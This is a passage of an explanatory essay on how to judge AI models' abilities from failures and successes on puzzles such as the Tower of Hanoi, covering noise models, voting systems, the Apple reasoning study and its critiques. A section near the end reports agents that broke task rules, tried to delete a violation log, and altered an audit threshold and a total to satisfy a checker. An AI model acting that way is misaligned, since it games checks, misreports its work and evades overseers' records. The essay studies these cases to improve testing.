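The table gives its values for *r* = 0.0001, next to an independent-error model with the same accuracy at size 100.

| Size *c* | Accumulated noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

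With accumulated noise, accuracy stays almost perfect on small tasks, because the model still writes the right token when the noise is below the threshold, and writing it removes the small error. As tasks grow, accuracy falls faster than it would with independent errors, but at very large sizes it falls more slowly.

The slow decline at large sizes follows from the integral. When *c* is large, its upper limit *y* is close to zero, so *e*<sup>−t</sup> is close to 1 and γ(*s*, *y*) is close to *y*<sup>s</sup>/*s*. This gives

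$$a \approx \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2+1)}\left(\frac{q}{2rc^{2\alpha}}\right)^{q/2},$$

which is proportional to *c*<sup>−αq</sup>. (The main text of the paper prints the exponent as −2αq, but the formula and the paper's own appendix both give −αq.) In the example, accuracy eventually falls as 1/*c*², so doubling the size divides it by about four.

Raju and Netrapalli reject the idea that errors are independent, for two reasons. They say a formula of the form (1 − *r*)<sup>length</sup> does not fit their data well, although they don't report a goodness-of-fit score. They also argue that the numbers governing attention stay the same while a model writes its answer. If the model misreads a token early on, the same misreading can affect every later step.

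### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts and usually 200 trials at each size. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of multiplications and additions, picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking neighbours, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed procedure, binary addition, and multiplication by 7,869.

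In the Tower of Hanoi test, models had to give the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The disks were relabelled at random so that a model couldn't recite a memorised solution, and the prompt included a rule that determines every move. Accuracy still fell steeply as *c* grew, and the formula fitted the decline. With the fitted values, accuracy falls to about 60% at 34 moves for DeepSeek R1, 62 for Flash and 115 for Pro. These models are from 2025, so the lengths are a poor guide to newer ones.

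The formula described most of the 24 combinations of task and model well. It overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists, and it failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate the assumption that one small network handles every size.

To check this, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" but made the model carry out the school method digit by digit, writing out each step. Pro's accuracy then followed the formula. This supports their explanation, but the fitted *q* was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of error directions.

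### What a good fit can and cannot show

Raju and Netrapalli take the fit as evidence that models fail on long tasks because small random errors accumulate, not because their reasoning collapses. The fit does support this explanation, because a formula with only two adjustable numbers could easily have failed to match the data, and in one case it did. But a good fit doesn't rule out other mechanisms.

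Averaged over all tasks and models, the formula fits equally well with α = 1/2 and α = 1, so the fit doesn't settle how the noise accumulates. The researchers prefer 1 because it gives values of *q* that are easier to interpret. The choice makes a large difference beyond the tested sizes. For Pro on the chain of multiplications and additions, both versions fit closely, but at very large sizes a tenfold increase in size divides accuracy by about 70 in one version and by about 10 in the other.

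A system that makes no random slips can also produce the same curve. Suppose a solver works perfectly until it runs out of room for its working, and the room it needs varies from case to case. Each case then has its own size limit, and the solver always succeeds up to that limit and always fails above it. If 98% of cases have a limit of at least 50, 63% a limit of at least 100 and 22% a limit of at least 200, the average accuracy matches the example exactly. Any curve that only falls can arise this way, so a smooth average may hide a sudden failure in every case. Such failures are plausible, as *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses a theory in which accuracy collapses once a task requires more information than a model can output.

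Changing the task is more informative than fitting another curve. If the prompt states the rule for every move and accuracy still falls, an inability to find a method can't be the cause. The model may be failing to follow the method, because of noise or for some other reason.

Raju and Netrapalli also tested whether labelling each digit with its place would help, as it should if attention strays to the wrong digits. They had Flash write each number as a polynomial, with the hundreds digit, for example, as the coefficient of *x*², and then multiply the polynomials. Flash's accuracy then fell to about 60% at 16 digits instead of 7, compared with 11 for the stronger Pro model using the ordinary prompt. This result is better evidence for the attention explanation than the fit is, but it isn't conclusive, because the new prompt also changed the multiplication procedure and made the model write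 out more of its working.

### A million moves without an error

If each move is 99.9% accurate and errors are independent, the chance of solving the puzzle with 20 disks is about 10<sup>−456</sup>. Repeating the whole puzzle until one attempt succeeds soon becomes impractical as disks are added. A 95% chance of at least one perfect solution requires 7 attempts with 10 disks, 179 with 12 and about 11,000 with 13.

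Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The system, MAKER, uses a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and handles each move separately:

1. A program starts a fresh call to the model. It gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
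2. The model answers with the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such answers are more often wrong.
4. The program collects more answers until one has three more votes than any other. It then passes the winning position to the next call.

Each call starts afresh, so the model's input never includes the record of earlier moves. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate of single moves stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

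Voting works because it multiplies small advantages. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, and suppose that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>k</sup> times as likely, because it has *k* more right votes than wrong ones. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

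$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

If *p* is 99.9% on every move, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

The 20-disk result shows what the whole system can do. GPT-4.1 mini didn't choose the strategy, decide how to divide the task or count the votes. The prompt told it to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move, and to make the only other legal move in between, so the model only had to read a position and apply that rule. Saying that "GPT-4.1 mini can solve 20 disks" would leave out most of what made the solution possible. Similarly, the model's failure on a long puzzle when used alone doesn't show that a system built around it must fail.

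The experiment also didn't test the system beyond its development range, because the system was developed for 20 disks. Its format checker accepts only positions with exactly the disks 1 to 20, and its strategy works only for an even number of disks. With 19 or 21 disks, the same moves would take the stack to the wrong peg.

One move took 18 votes to settle, far more than any other, and came close to exposing a weakness in the method. Nothing about the move looks especially difficult. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model treated disk 14 as the top of its stack when it was at the bottom. Several calls made this mistake independently, so votes on that move were much less reliable than the average error rate suggests.

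### Moves that voting cannot fix

Voting helps only if *p* is above one half. Suppose the model gets a particular move right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right move to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%. A system that handles each move in isolation can't recover, because the next call receives the wrong position and no record that would reveal the mistake.

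The average error rate doesn't reveal this problem. In a puzzle of 1,023 moves, a model that always gets one particular move wrong and all the others right has an average accuracy of 99.9%, the same as the solver in the earlier table. That solver completes the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time, and voting would make it nearly perfect, but the model that always misses the same move never completes the puzzle, even with voting.

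Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found moves like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, *n* red and *n* blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty square between them, and have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers gave the models an optimal strategy and compared three methods: one move per call, one move per call with voting, and their own method, LEAD. GPT-5.2, which they ran at low reasoning effort, had these success rates:

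| *n* | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the system almost always succeeds at *n* = 14 and 16 but always fails at 15 and 17, so testing only a few sizes can give misleading results. A constant, independent error rate can't produce this pattern, because it would make longer puzzles always harder. Another model, o4-mini, declined steadily with voting, from 76% at *n* = 11 to 16% at 12 and 0% at 13.

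Pushkin and Abbé traced the failures to a few hard moves. At *n* = 15, GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves but got some wrong more than half the time. When the models made errors, they had usually chosen the right move but miscopied the board. For example, when a red checker joined a long block of red checkers, o4-mini tended to write one too few. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks, possibly because every disk has its own number. Different models failed on largely different moves, so a move's difficulty depends partly on the model.

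LEAD gives the system some ability to recover. If several answers for a move all agree, the program accepts that answer. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time from both the current position and the previous one. The program discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest.

GPT-5.2 got its hardest move at *n* = 15 right half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier. Its failures on that move therefore don't show that it was unable to make the move. The finding also complicates Sinha and colleagues' account, in which earlier text is a source of error, because having a few correct moves in its context helped the model.

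LEAD scored 80% at *n* = 17, but only after Pushkin and Abbé changed its settings in response to that size. The original settings would have given almost no success, because the sampled answers often agreed on the same wrong move, so they drew 70 answers for each move instead of 17. Each solution took about 44 million tokens, compared with 2 million for ordinary voting.

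## What a failure beyond the range shows

Suppose developers build an adder on sums of up to 20 digits, and it then gets every 100-digit sum wrong. The natural conclusion is that it can't add 100-digit numbers. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. Every test sum had a right answer, and the testers scored the adder's answers correctly.
2. No limit on time, memory or output caused the failure.
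3. The failure was not an accumulation of small slips in a method that the adder otherwise followed.
4. The adder was doing the task that the testers had in mind.
5. Any adder with the ability would have succeeded under these conditions.

The failure and the last premise, that an able adder would have succeeded, are strictly enough to prove inability. But that premise is hard to judge directly, and the other four rule out the most common reasons an able adder might fail. For example, the school-rule adder with a 60-character answer field fails only because the answer doesn't fit.

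Researchers at Apple made the best-known argument of this kind about language models in June 2025. Critics challenged nearly every step, the researchers revised their paper, and others repeated parts of the experiment, so there is evidence on most of the argument's premises.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. They used puzzles because they could increase the size while keeping the rules the same, and because a simulator could check every move:

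- In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of *N* disks to another peg .
- In Checker Jumping, *N* red and *N* blue checkers swap sides .
- In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for two or three pairs, and three people for more.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target arrangement, moving one top block at a time.

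The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and o3-mini at two effort settings. For comparison, the researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary counterpart of R1. All the models date from early 2025 or slightly before. Each model gave 25 answers for each puzzle at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A solution counted only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the target position, but it didn't have to be the shortest.

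On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks.

Three further findings suggested that the length of the answers alone didn't explain the collapse. First, as the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more working until they neared the point of collapse, then wrote less, although they usually had plenty of tokens left. This drop was clearest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Second, putting a solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which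 takes 11.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities". In a comment dated 10 June 2025, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came mainly from the design of the experiment. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

### Puzzles without a solution

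Lawsen's clearest point is that the first version of Apple's paper included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat for three people, but the paper counted these cases as failures, so a model that correctly answered "impossible" would have scored zero on them.

This criticism was right, and the later version of the paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues explain that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the problem. They add that their main finding stands because models mostly fail from three pairs onwards. That is also right, since the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

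Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with another reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. They tried 2 to 100 pairs, with ten attempts at each setting. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, for which the puzzle is solvable with at most three pairs, or with a four-person boat, even with 100 pairs. It struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. Failure at the small three-pair puzzle was therefore a weakness of particular models in early 2025 that other reasoning models of that year didn't share.

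The number of pairs is a poor measure of this puzzle's difficulty, so the success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Each actor stays with their agent, so no position breaks the rule. The plan takes 197 crossings, but they repeat the same pattern. Solving the puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three takes far fewer crossings, but most choices don't lead to a solution.

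A smaller concern is that Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format. They report that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which is impossible with all 25 answers but fits 4 out of 22. If long answers failed to follow the format more often than short ones, leaving them out would understate the decline, which would not support the critics' case.

Testers can check that the cases are solvable and scored correctly by running a reference solver on them and passing its answers through the same scoring program. If the solver finds no solution, or a correct solution scores zero, the model's failure shows nothing about its ability.

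### Limits on output

The Tower of Hanoi raises a different problem, because the answer roughly doubles in length with every disk. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, which gives these lengths for one full list of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
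| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The Claude and DeepSeek models could not fit the 13-disk solution within their limit of 64,000 tokens. By Lawsen's estimate, a model with a limit of 100,000 tokens could fit that solution, but not the one for 14 disks. The later version of Apple's paper drops every size above 12 disks. Even the 12-disk solution may not have fit, because the prompt told models to include the complete list of moves in their working as well as in the final answer, and two lists of 4,095 moves exceed 64,000 tokens. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, where one list takes up 4% of the limit or less.

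An early draft of Lawsen's comment assumed that models repeat the whole list at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where they failed. Lawsen withdrew that assumption after readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the revised comment, Lawsen says that models stop before they run out of room, and cites an answer that breaks off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". *Lost in Context* (2026) uses Tower of Hanoi prompts to measure related behaviour, which it calls context anxiety.

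An answer that stops early is easy to recognise because every move up to that point is legal. Shojaee and colleagues instead report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Running out of space at move 255 can't directly cause a wrong move at move 40. Limited space could still have an indirect effect if a model reasons less carefully from the start when a problem needs a long answer.

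Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each new request starting from the position the model had reached. They ran ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and the attempts consistently failed from eight disks onwards. The model also wrote less working per request at the largest sizes.

In a second version, two copies of the model took turns. They began to struggle at only four disks. They kept using many tokens and mostly made legal moves, but often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal. So the model can fail without reducing its token use.

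In 2026, Pushkin and Abbé compared two ways to shorten models' outputs, giving the models a correct strategy in the prompt. A model either wrote as many moves as it could before a fresh call took over, or wrote one move per call. One move per call was generally more accurate, although GPT-5.2 did better with the longer stretches on large puzzles. Avoiding very long outputs is therefore not enough to remove the errors.

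Output limits explain the Claude and DeepSeek models' failures at 13 disks or more, and perhaps those at 12, but not the collapse at eight disks.

### Slips in a long answer

Small errors are a more serious rival explanation, because a solution with one wrong move counts as a complete failure. The simplest version of this explanation assumes the same error rate for every move at every puzzle size, which doesn't fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. If "almost every time" means that the model solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, its error rate was about 0.17% per move. At that rate it would solve 66% of eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none.

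The formula for accumulated noise from the previous section does better. With *q* = 2 and a noise rate that gives 95% accuracy at 31 moves, it predicts about 4% at 255 moves. This is only an illustration, because *q* is a guess, but it shows that a model's accuracy can fall from near-perfect to near-zero without any change in its method. Raju and Netrapalli draw the same conclusion from their own Tower of Hanoi test.

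Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out randomness as a source of errors. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. DeepSeek-R1 failed from eight disks onwards at temperature zero and from nine at the normal setting, so they concluded that random sampling doesn't cause the collapse.

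Sampling probably makes no difference in this puzzle, but slips can have other causes. If a model's internal calculation is slightly off, the likeliest token may itself be wrong. The test is also smaller than it looks, because there is only one standard puzzle for each number of disks, and 25 runs at temperature zero should all give much the same answer. The result at eight disks may therefore amount to a single wrong solution. In Blocks World, R1 collapsed at 4 blocks at temperature zero and at 30 blocks with normal sampling, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that sampling makes no difference.

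The researchers also considered a model inconsistent because it could fail before move 50 with 12 disks but get past move 100 with 10. Chance alone could explain this in individual runs. If each move has a 1% chance of being wrong, the first error comes within 50 moves in about 40% of runs and after move 100 in 37%. A consistent difference between the two sizes in the average position of the first error would be harder to attribute to chance.

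A better test compares the whole task with its parts. Pushkin and Abbé discuss the *compositionality gap*, the difference between a model's success rate on a whole task and the product of its success rates on the separate steps. Suppose a model gets each of the 255 moves in the eight-disk puzzle right 99.9% of the time when it starts from the correct position. If independent errors were the only problem, it would solve the whole puzzle 77% of the time. If it solves the puzzle only 5% of the time, writing the long answer must be making the moves less accurate. If it consistently gets certain moves wrong when they are tested separately, the problem is at those moves.

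The evidence on individual moves suggests that models fail the Tower of Hanoi because of slips rather than a missing ability. Meyerson and colleagues' system solved the 20-disk puzzle by taking a vote on each move. But in Checkers Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found a few moves that models got wrong more often than not. The same drop in accuracy can therefore have different causes in two puzzles from the same experiment.

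### Doing a different task well

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

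This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level required the same moves, so the reward couldn't distinguish between them.

Watching the agent play shows that it can cope with new levels, even though it fails when the coin is moved. A tester who looked only at the score might conclude the opposite. But the agent's skill at running and jumping doesn't show that it could find the coin if it pursued it. It may never have learned to recognise a coin, because its training didn't require it to.

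To test whether a system has learned a different goal from the intended one, testers need cases where the two goals require different actions, and they need to score each goal separately. In CoinRun, they can put the coin in the middle of the level and count how often the agent reaches the coin and how often it reaches the end. Langosco and colleagues also found that the problem became much rarer when they placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels. This result shows what such an agent can learn, but the retrained agent is a new system with a wider development range.

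Language models can also do a different task from the one the testers score. If a model answers a 100-digit sum with "about 3.2 × 10<sup>99</sup>", it has given an estimate. The testers should ask for every digit before they judge whether it can add.

Apple's experiment contains a similar case. Lawsen points out that the original Blocks World prompt asked for the *minimum* sequence of moves, while the scoring accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a valid one, so a model that followed the instruction attempted a harder task than the scoring required. The later version's prompt asks only for a sequence of moves. Running both wordings on the same puzzles would show how much the difference matters.

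River Crossing is another example. Shojaee and colleagues print some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working on the two-pair puzzle. The model writes that the rule about actors and agents isn't clear to it, restates the rule, and then objects to a safe position, which the researchers label a false alarm. If a model applies a stricter rule than the real one, it may reject every correct solution. Testers can check for this by showing the model single positions and asking which are allowed. If it gets these wrong, it has trouble with the rule, and its failure on the puzzle is poor evidence about its ability to plan.

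The researchers suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. This explanation is doubtful at three pairs, because that puzzle is an old and well-known riddle, usually told about jealous husbands and their wives. The new wording may have hidden the resemblance, which testers could check by giving the models both versions.

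### Which ability the failure concerns

Whether an able system would have succeeded depends on what "able" means. Someone who knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and can find the next move from any position, may still be unable to recite a thousand moves without a mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to separate finding a method from carrying it out by adding pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, to the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, the pseudocode gave the standard recursive method, which is to move all the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, then move the smaller ones on top of it. Performance didn't improve, so the failure can't have been caused by not knowing a method. The pseudocode may have added nothing because the models already knew this one.

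Critics had objected that the Tower of Hanoi was a special case because its algorithm is so familiar. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping and again found no meaningful improvement. This second result is much weaker, because the pseudocode doesn't specify which moves to make. It tries each possible move in turn and backs up whenever it gets stuck. With two checkers of each colour, it reaches a dead end after two moves. A model that followed it would still have to search and keep track of every failed attempt. The result therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that models fail at "prescribed steps". Pushkin and Abbé's prompts, which gave an optimal strategy, are a better test of that claim.

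Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves, specifically a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen calls the experiment preliminary and says the budget didn't allow enough trials for firm statistics.

Even with more trials, asking a model to write a program for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would show less than it might seem to. The usual recursive program is a few lines long and works for any number of disks, so it is no harder to write for 15 disks than for three. The program is also a standard textbook example, so a model could recall it. A better test would change the rules or the starting position so that the familiar program gives the wrong answer, and ask for a program that solves the new puzzle.

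Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reasoning, and compare using a program to using software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a fair reason to study written-out solutions, but it narrows the conclusion. The experiment shows that, in the first half of 2025, these models could not reliably write out a solution for eight or more disks in a single answer. It doesn't show that they lacked a general method for the puzzle, and Lawsen's small test suggests that at least some of them could produce one.

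### Competence and performance

Linguists following Noam Chomsky distinguish *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker says and understands on a given occasion. English speakers know the grammar that produces a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another, but they get lost in it because they can't hold all the parts in memory.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines. He argues that a machine may fail where a person succeeds because the two work under different constraints, and that a fair comparison should make those constraints as similar as possible. Few people could recite the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without touching the puzzle or taking notes, but nobody would conclude from this that they don't understand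 it.

One objection is that if every failure can be blamed on some constraint, no test can ever show inability. The adder with 20 column tables ignores every digit past the 20th, but someone could say that it is competent at addition and only lacks more tables.

One reply is to count a constraint as an excuse only if removing it restores success without supplying any part of the solution. Widening the 60-character answer field meets this condition because the extra space contains no information about adding, but adding a new table for column 21 doesn't, since the table contains the results of adding. A borderline case is a programmer rewriting the 128-bit adder to use larger units of memory. She may have removed a limit or written a new program, and testers should decide which before they see any results.

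The stronger reply is to name in advance what would count as inability. For the eight-disk puzzle, testers could write down that they will conclude a model can't carry out the rule if all of the following are true:

- It solves three-disk puzzles in the same format.
- The prompt states the rule for choosing every move, and the model correctly explains which moves are legal.
- It has ten times as many tokens as a correct answer needs.
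- When it starts from the correct position, there is at least one of the 255 moves that it gets wrong in more than half of 50 attempts.

A defender of the model can object to these conditions before the test, but can't invent a new excuse afterwards. If the model fails, the conclusion still applies only to the conditions tested. In Checkers Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found that GPT-5.2 could solve some hard moves partway through an answer but failed at them when they came first. It would be correct to say that the model can't make such a move at the start of an answer, but not that it can't make the move at all.

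### Nine tasks in 2026

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended Apple's approach to nine tasks. Three of Apple's puzzles remain: the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. The others are:

- Boolean satisfiability, which means choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of logical conditions holds
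- cryptarithmetic, in which letters stand for digits in a sum
- graph colouring, in which linked points need different colours
- measuring an exact amount of water with two jugs
- Sudoku
- Rubik's Cube

The tests covered GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at five or more levels of difficulty. All six models came out in 2025, and considerably stronger ones have appeared since, so the levels these six reached are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

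GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro Preview over 70%. Average success fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4. The models' ranking varied by task. GPT-5 Pro passed Boolean satisfiability at every level up to level 6, but it failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4, where Gemini and DeepSeek succeeded. DeepSeek was the only model to solve Rubik's Cube at level 6. These results are evidence against each model having a single limit on the complexity it can handle.

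Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics. They argue that a model with a genuine algorithm would get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns would fail abruptly. But they also note that if errors are independent, accuracy is *p* raised to the number of moves, where *p* is the chance of getting each move right, and that this produces a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. An abrupt fall therefore can't be used to tell the two kinds of model apart. They also define the point of collapse as the level at which accuracy falls fastest, but even a gradual decline has such a point.

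The study's scoring also groups together failures that may have different causes. It counts a result as a "collapse" if the model doesn't produce a complete, readable answer within its token budget, which doesn't grow with difficulty. The study describes the failures at level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi as collapses, so some of those answers may have been too long or in the wrong format.

Some of the tasks may also measure something other than their names suggest. Only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro passed Sudoku at level 1, which was meant to check that models understood the rules and the format. When most systems fail at the easiest level, the format is an obvious possible cause, and here the models had to read and write the grid as a string of 81 characters. For Rubik's Cube, the study lists the input as the sequence of turns that scrambled the cube. If the prompt includes that sequence, a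 model can solve the cube without any search by undoing the turns in reverse order. Failure would then show trouble with reversing a list, and even the success at level 6 would be weak evidence of an ability to solve cubes.

The 2026 results confirm that models released in late 2025 still became less accurate as such puzzles got larger. They don't show why, because the study didn't vary the token budget, test single moves or supply a strategy.

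### Telling the explanations apart

A failure can have more than one cause. On a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a model may make an illegal move at step 40 and also have an output limit too short for the full solution. Testers should change one condition at a time and rerun the same cases, so they can tell which change led to any recovery.

| Explanation of the failure | Test that separates it from the others | Result that supports it |
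|---|---|---|
| The case has no solution, or the scoring is wrong | Run a reference solver and pass its answers through the same scoring | The solver finds no solution, or its correct answer scores zero |
| The system ran out of time, memory or output | Raise only that limit | Success returns, and the earlier answers were correct until they broke off |
| The system stopped early although it had room | Keep the limit, but insist on a full answer or ask for it in short stretches | Success returns without any increase in the limit |
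| Small slips accumulated | Test each step from the correct position and multiply the success rates | Every step is usually right, and the product roughly matches success on the whole task |
| Long answers make each step less accurate | Compare the same steps alone and in the middle of a long answer | The steps are reliable alone but not in the long answer |
| A few steps are especially hard | Repeat each step many times from the correct position | Most steps are nearly always right, and a few are usually wrong |
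| The system misread the rules | Ask it which positions or moves the rules allow | It misjudges simple cases, and clearer wording restores success |
| The system pursued a different goal | Use cases in which the two goals call for different actions | It competently reaches the other goal |
| The system didn't know a method | State a rule that determines every step | Success returns with the rule and disappears without it |
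| The system's method works only inside the development range | Remove the limits, check the rules and the goal, and test single steps just inside and just outside the range | Single steps succeed inside the range and consistently fail outside it |

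## What success at every tested size shows

Suppose the adder passes the whole ladder, with every sum right at every length up to 320 digits. Most people would conclude that it can add numbers of any length. To get there from a finite list of correct sums, they need four premises:

1. The adder earned its passes by doing the task.
2. The tested sums represent the untested ones.
3. No rival rule agrees with addition on every tested sum and breaks later.
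4. The result belongs to the system and not to one lucky copy of it.

The second premise is false for an adder that can't carry far, because random sums rarely contain a long carry. The remedy is to test well-chosen extreme cases. The fourth premise matters to anyone who wants to build another copy, since copies trained with different seeds can differ widely beyond the development range, but it doesn't matter to a customer who will use the copy that passed.

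### Passing without doing the task

*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for examples of AI agents that act against their users' intentions. The winning entry gave an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle to an agent running on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The instructions required the agent to work out every move itself, without writing a program, and to enter at most 25 moves at a time. This was feasible because the puzzle can be solved in 255 moves, which fit in 11 entries, and the agent had 20 steps.

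The agent instead wrote a short program that generated all 255 moves. Software that guarded the puzzle detected this, declared the game invalid and recorded the violation in a file. The agent then tried to delete the file.

This case shows how a false pass could arise, although it wasn't one, because Turtayev and colleagues don't report a finished solution. Testers who saw only a correct final position would have credited the agent with working out 255 moves, when it had written a few lines of code. The program would have been fair if they had wanted to know whether the agent could solve the puzzle by any means. Deleting the record would have been unfair whichever ability they were testing.

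In another winning entry, the agent had to audit a list of payments, and a checking program rejected the audit because it reported too few suspicious ones. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000. A bug still kept the reported total at zero, so the agent changed the total to 5 by hand, and the checker gave it full marks. The agent later fixed the bug but left the threshold at 1,000. Under the original rules, only two of the five payments would have counted as suspicious.

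Entrants could refine their entries until an agent misbehaved, and only nine of the 295 entries won prizes, so these cases don't show how often agents tamper. But because agents can tamper, testers should keep the scoring program and its records out of the system's reach, and check how the system produced its answers. Testing at more sizes doesn't help here, because an agent that can edit its own score can pass at every size, just as a perfect adder would.

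### Quus and grue

The third premise is the hardest to support. Given any finite set of tests, someone can write down a rule that passes them all and fails later. The philosopher Saul Kripke invented the best-known example, "quus", in his book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes it as

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are less than } 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

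Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Every sum she has done fits both plus and quus. For 68 + 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. She will naturally say that she is applying the same rule as before, but her past sums don't settle which rule that was. Kripke writes, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

Kripke asks what fact about the woman makes it true that she meant plus all along, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Nobody doubts that she will answer 125. Testers instead want to know what the adder will answer, but they face the same difficulty, since the answers they have seen fit more than one rule.

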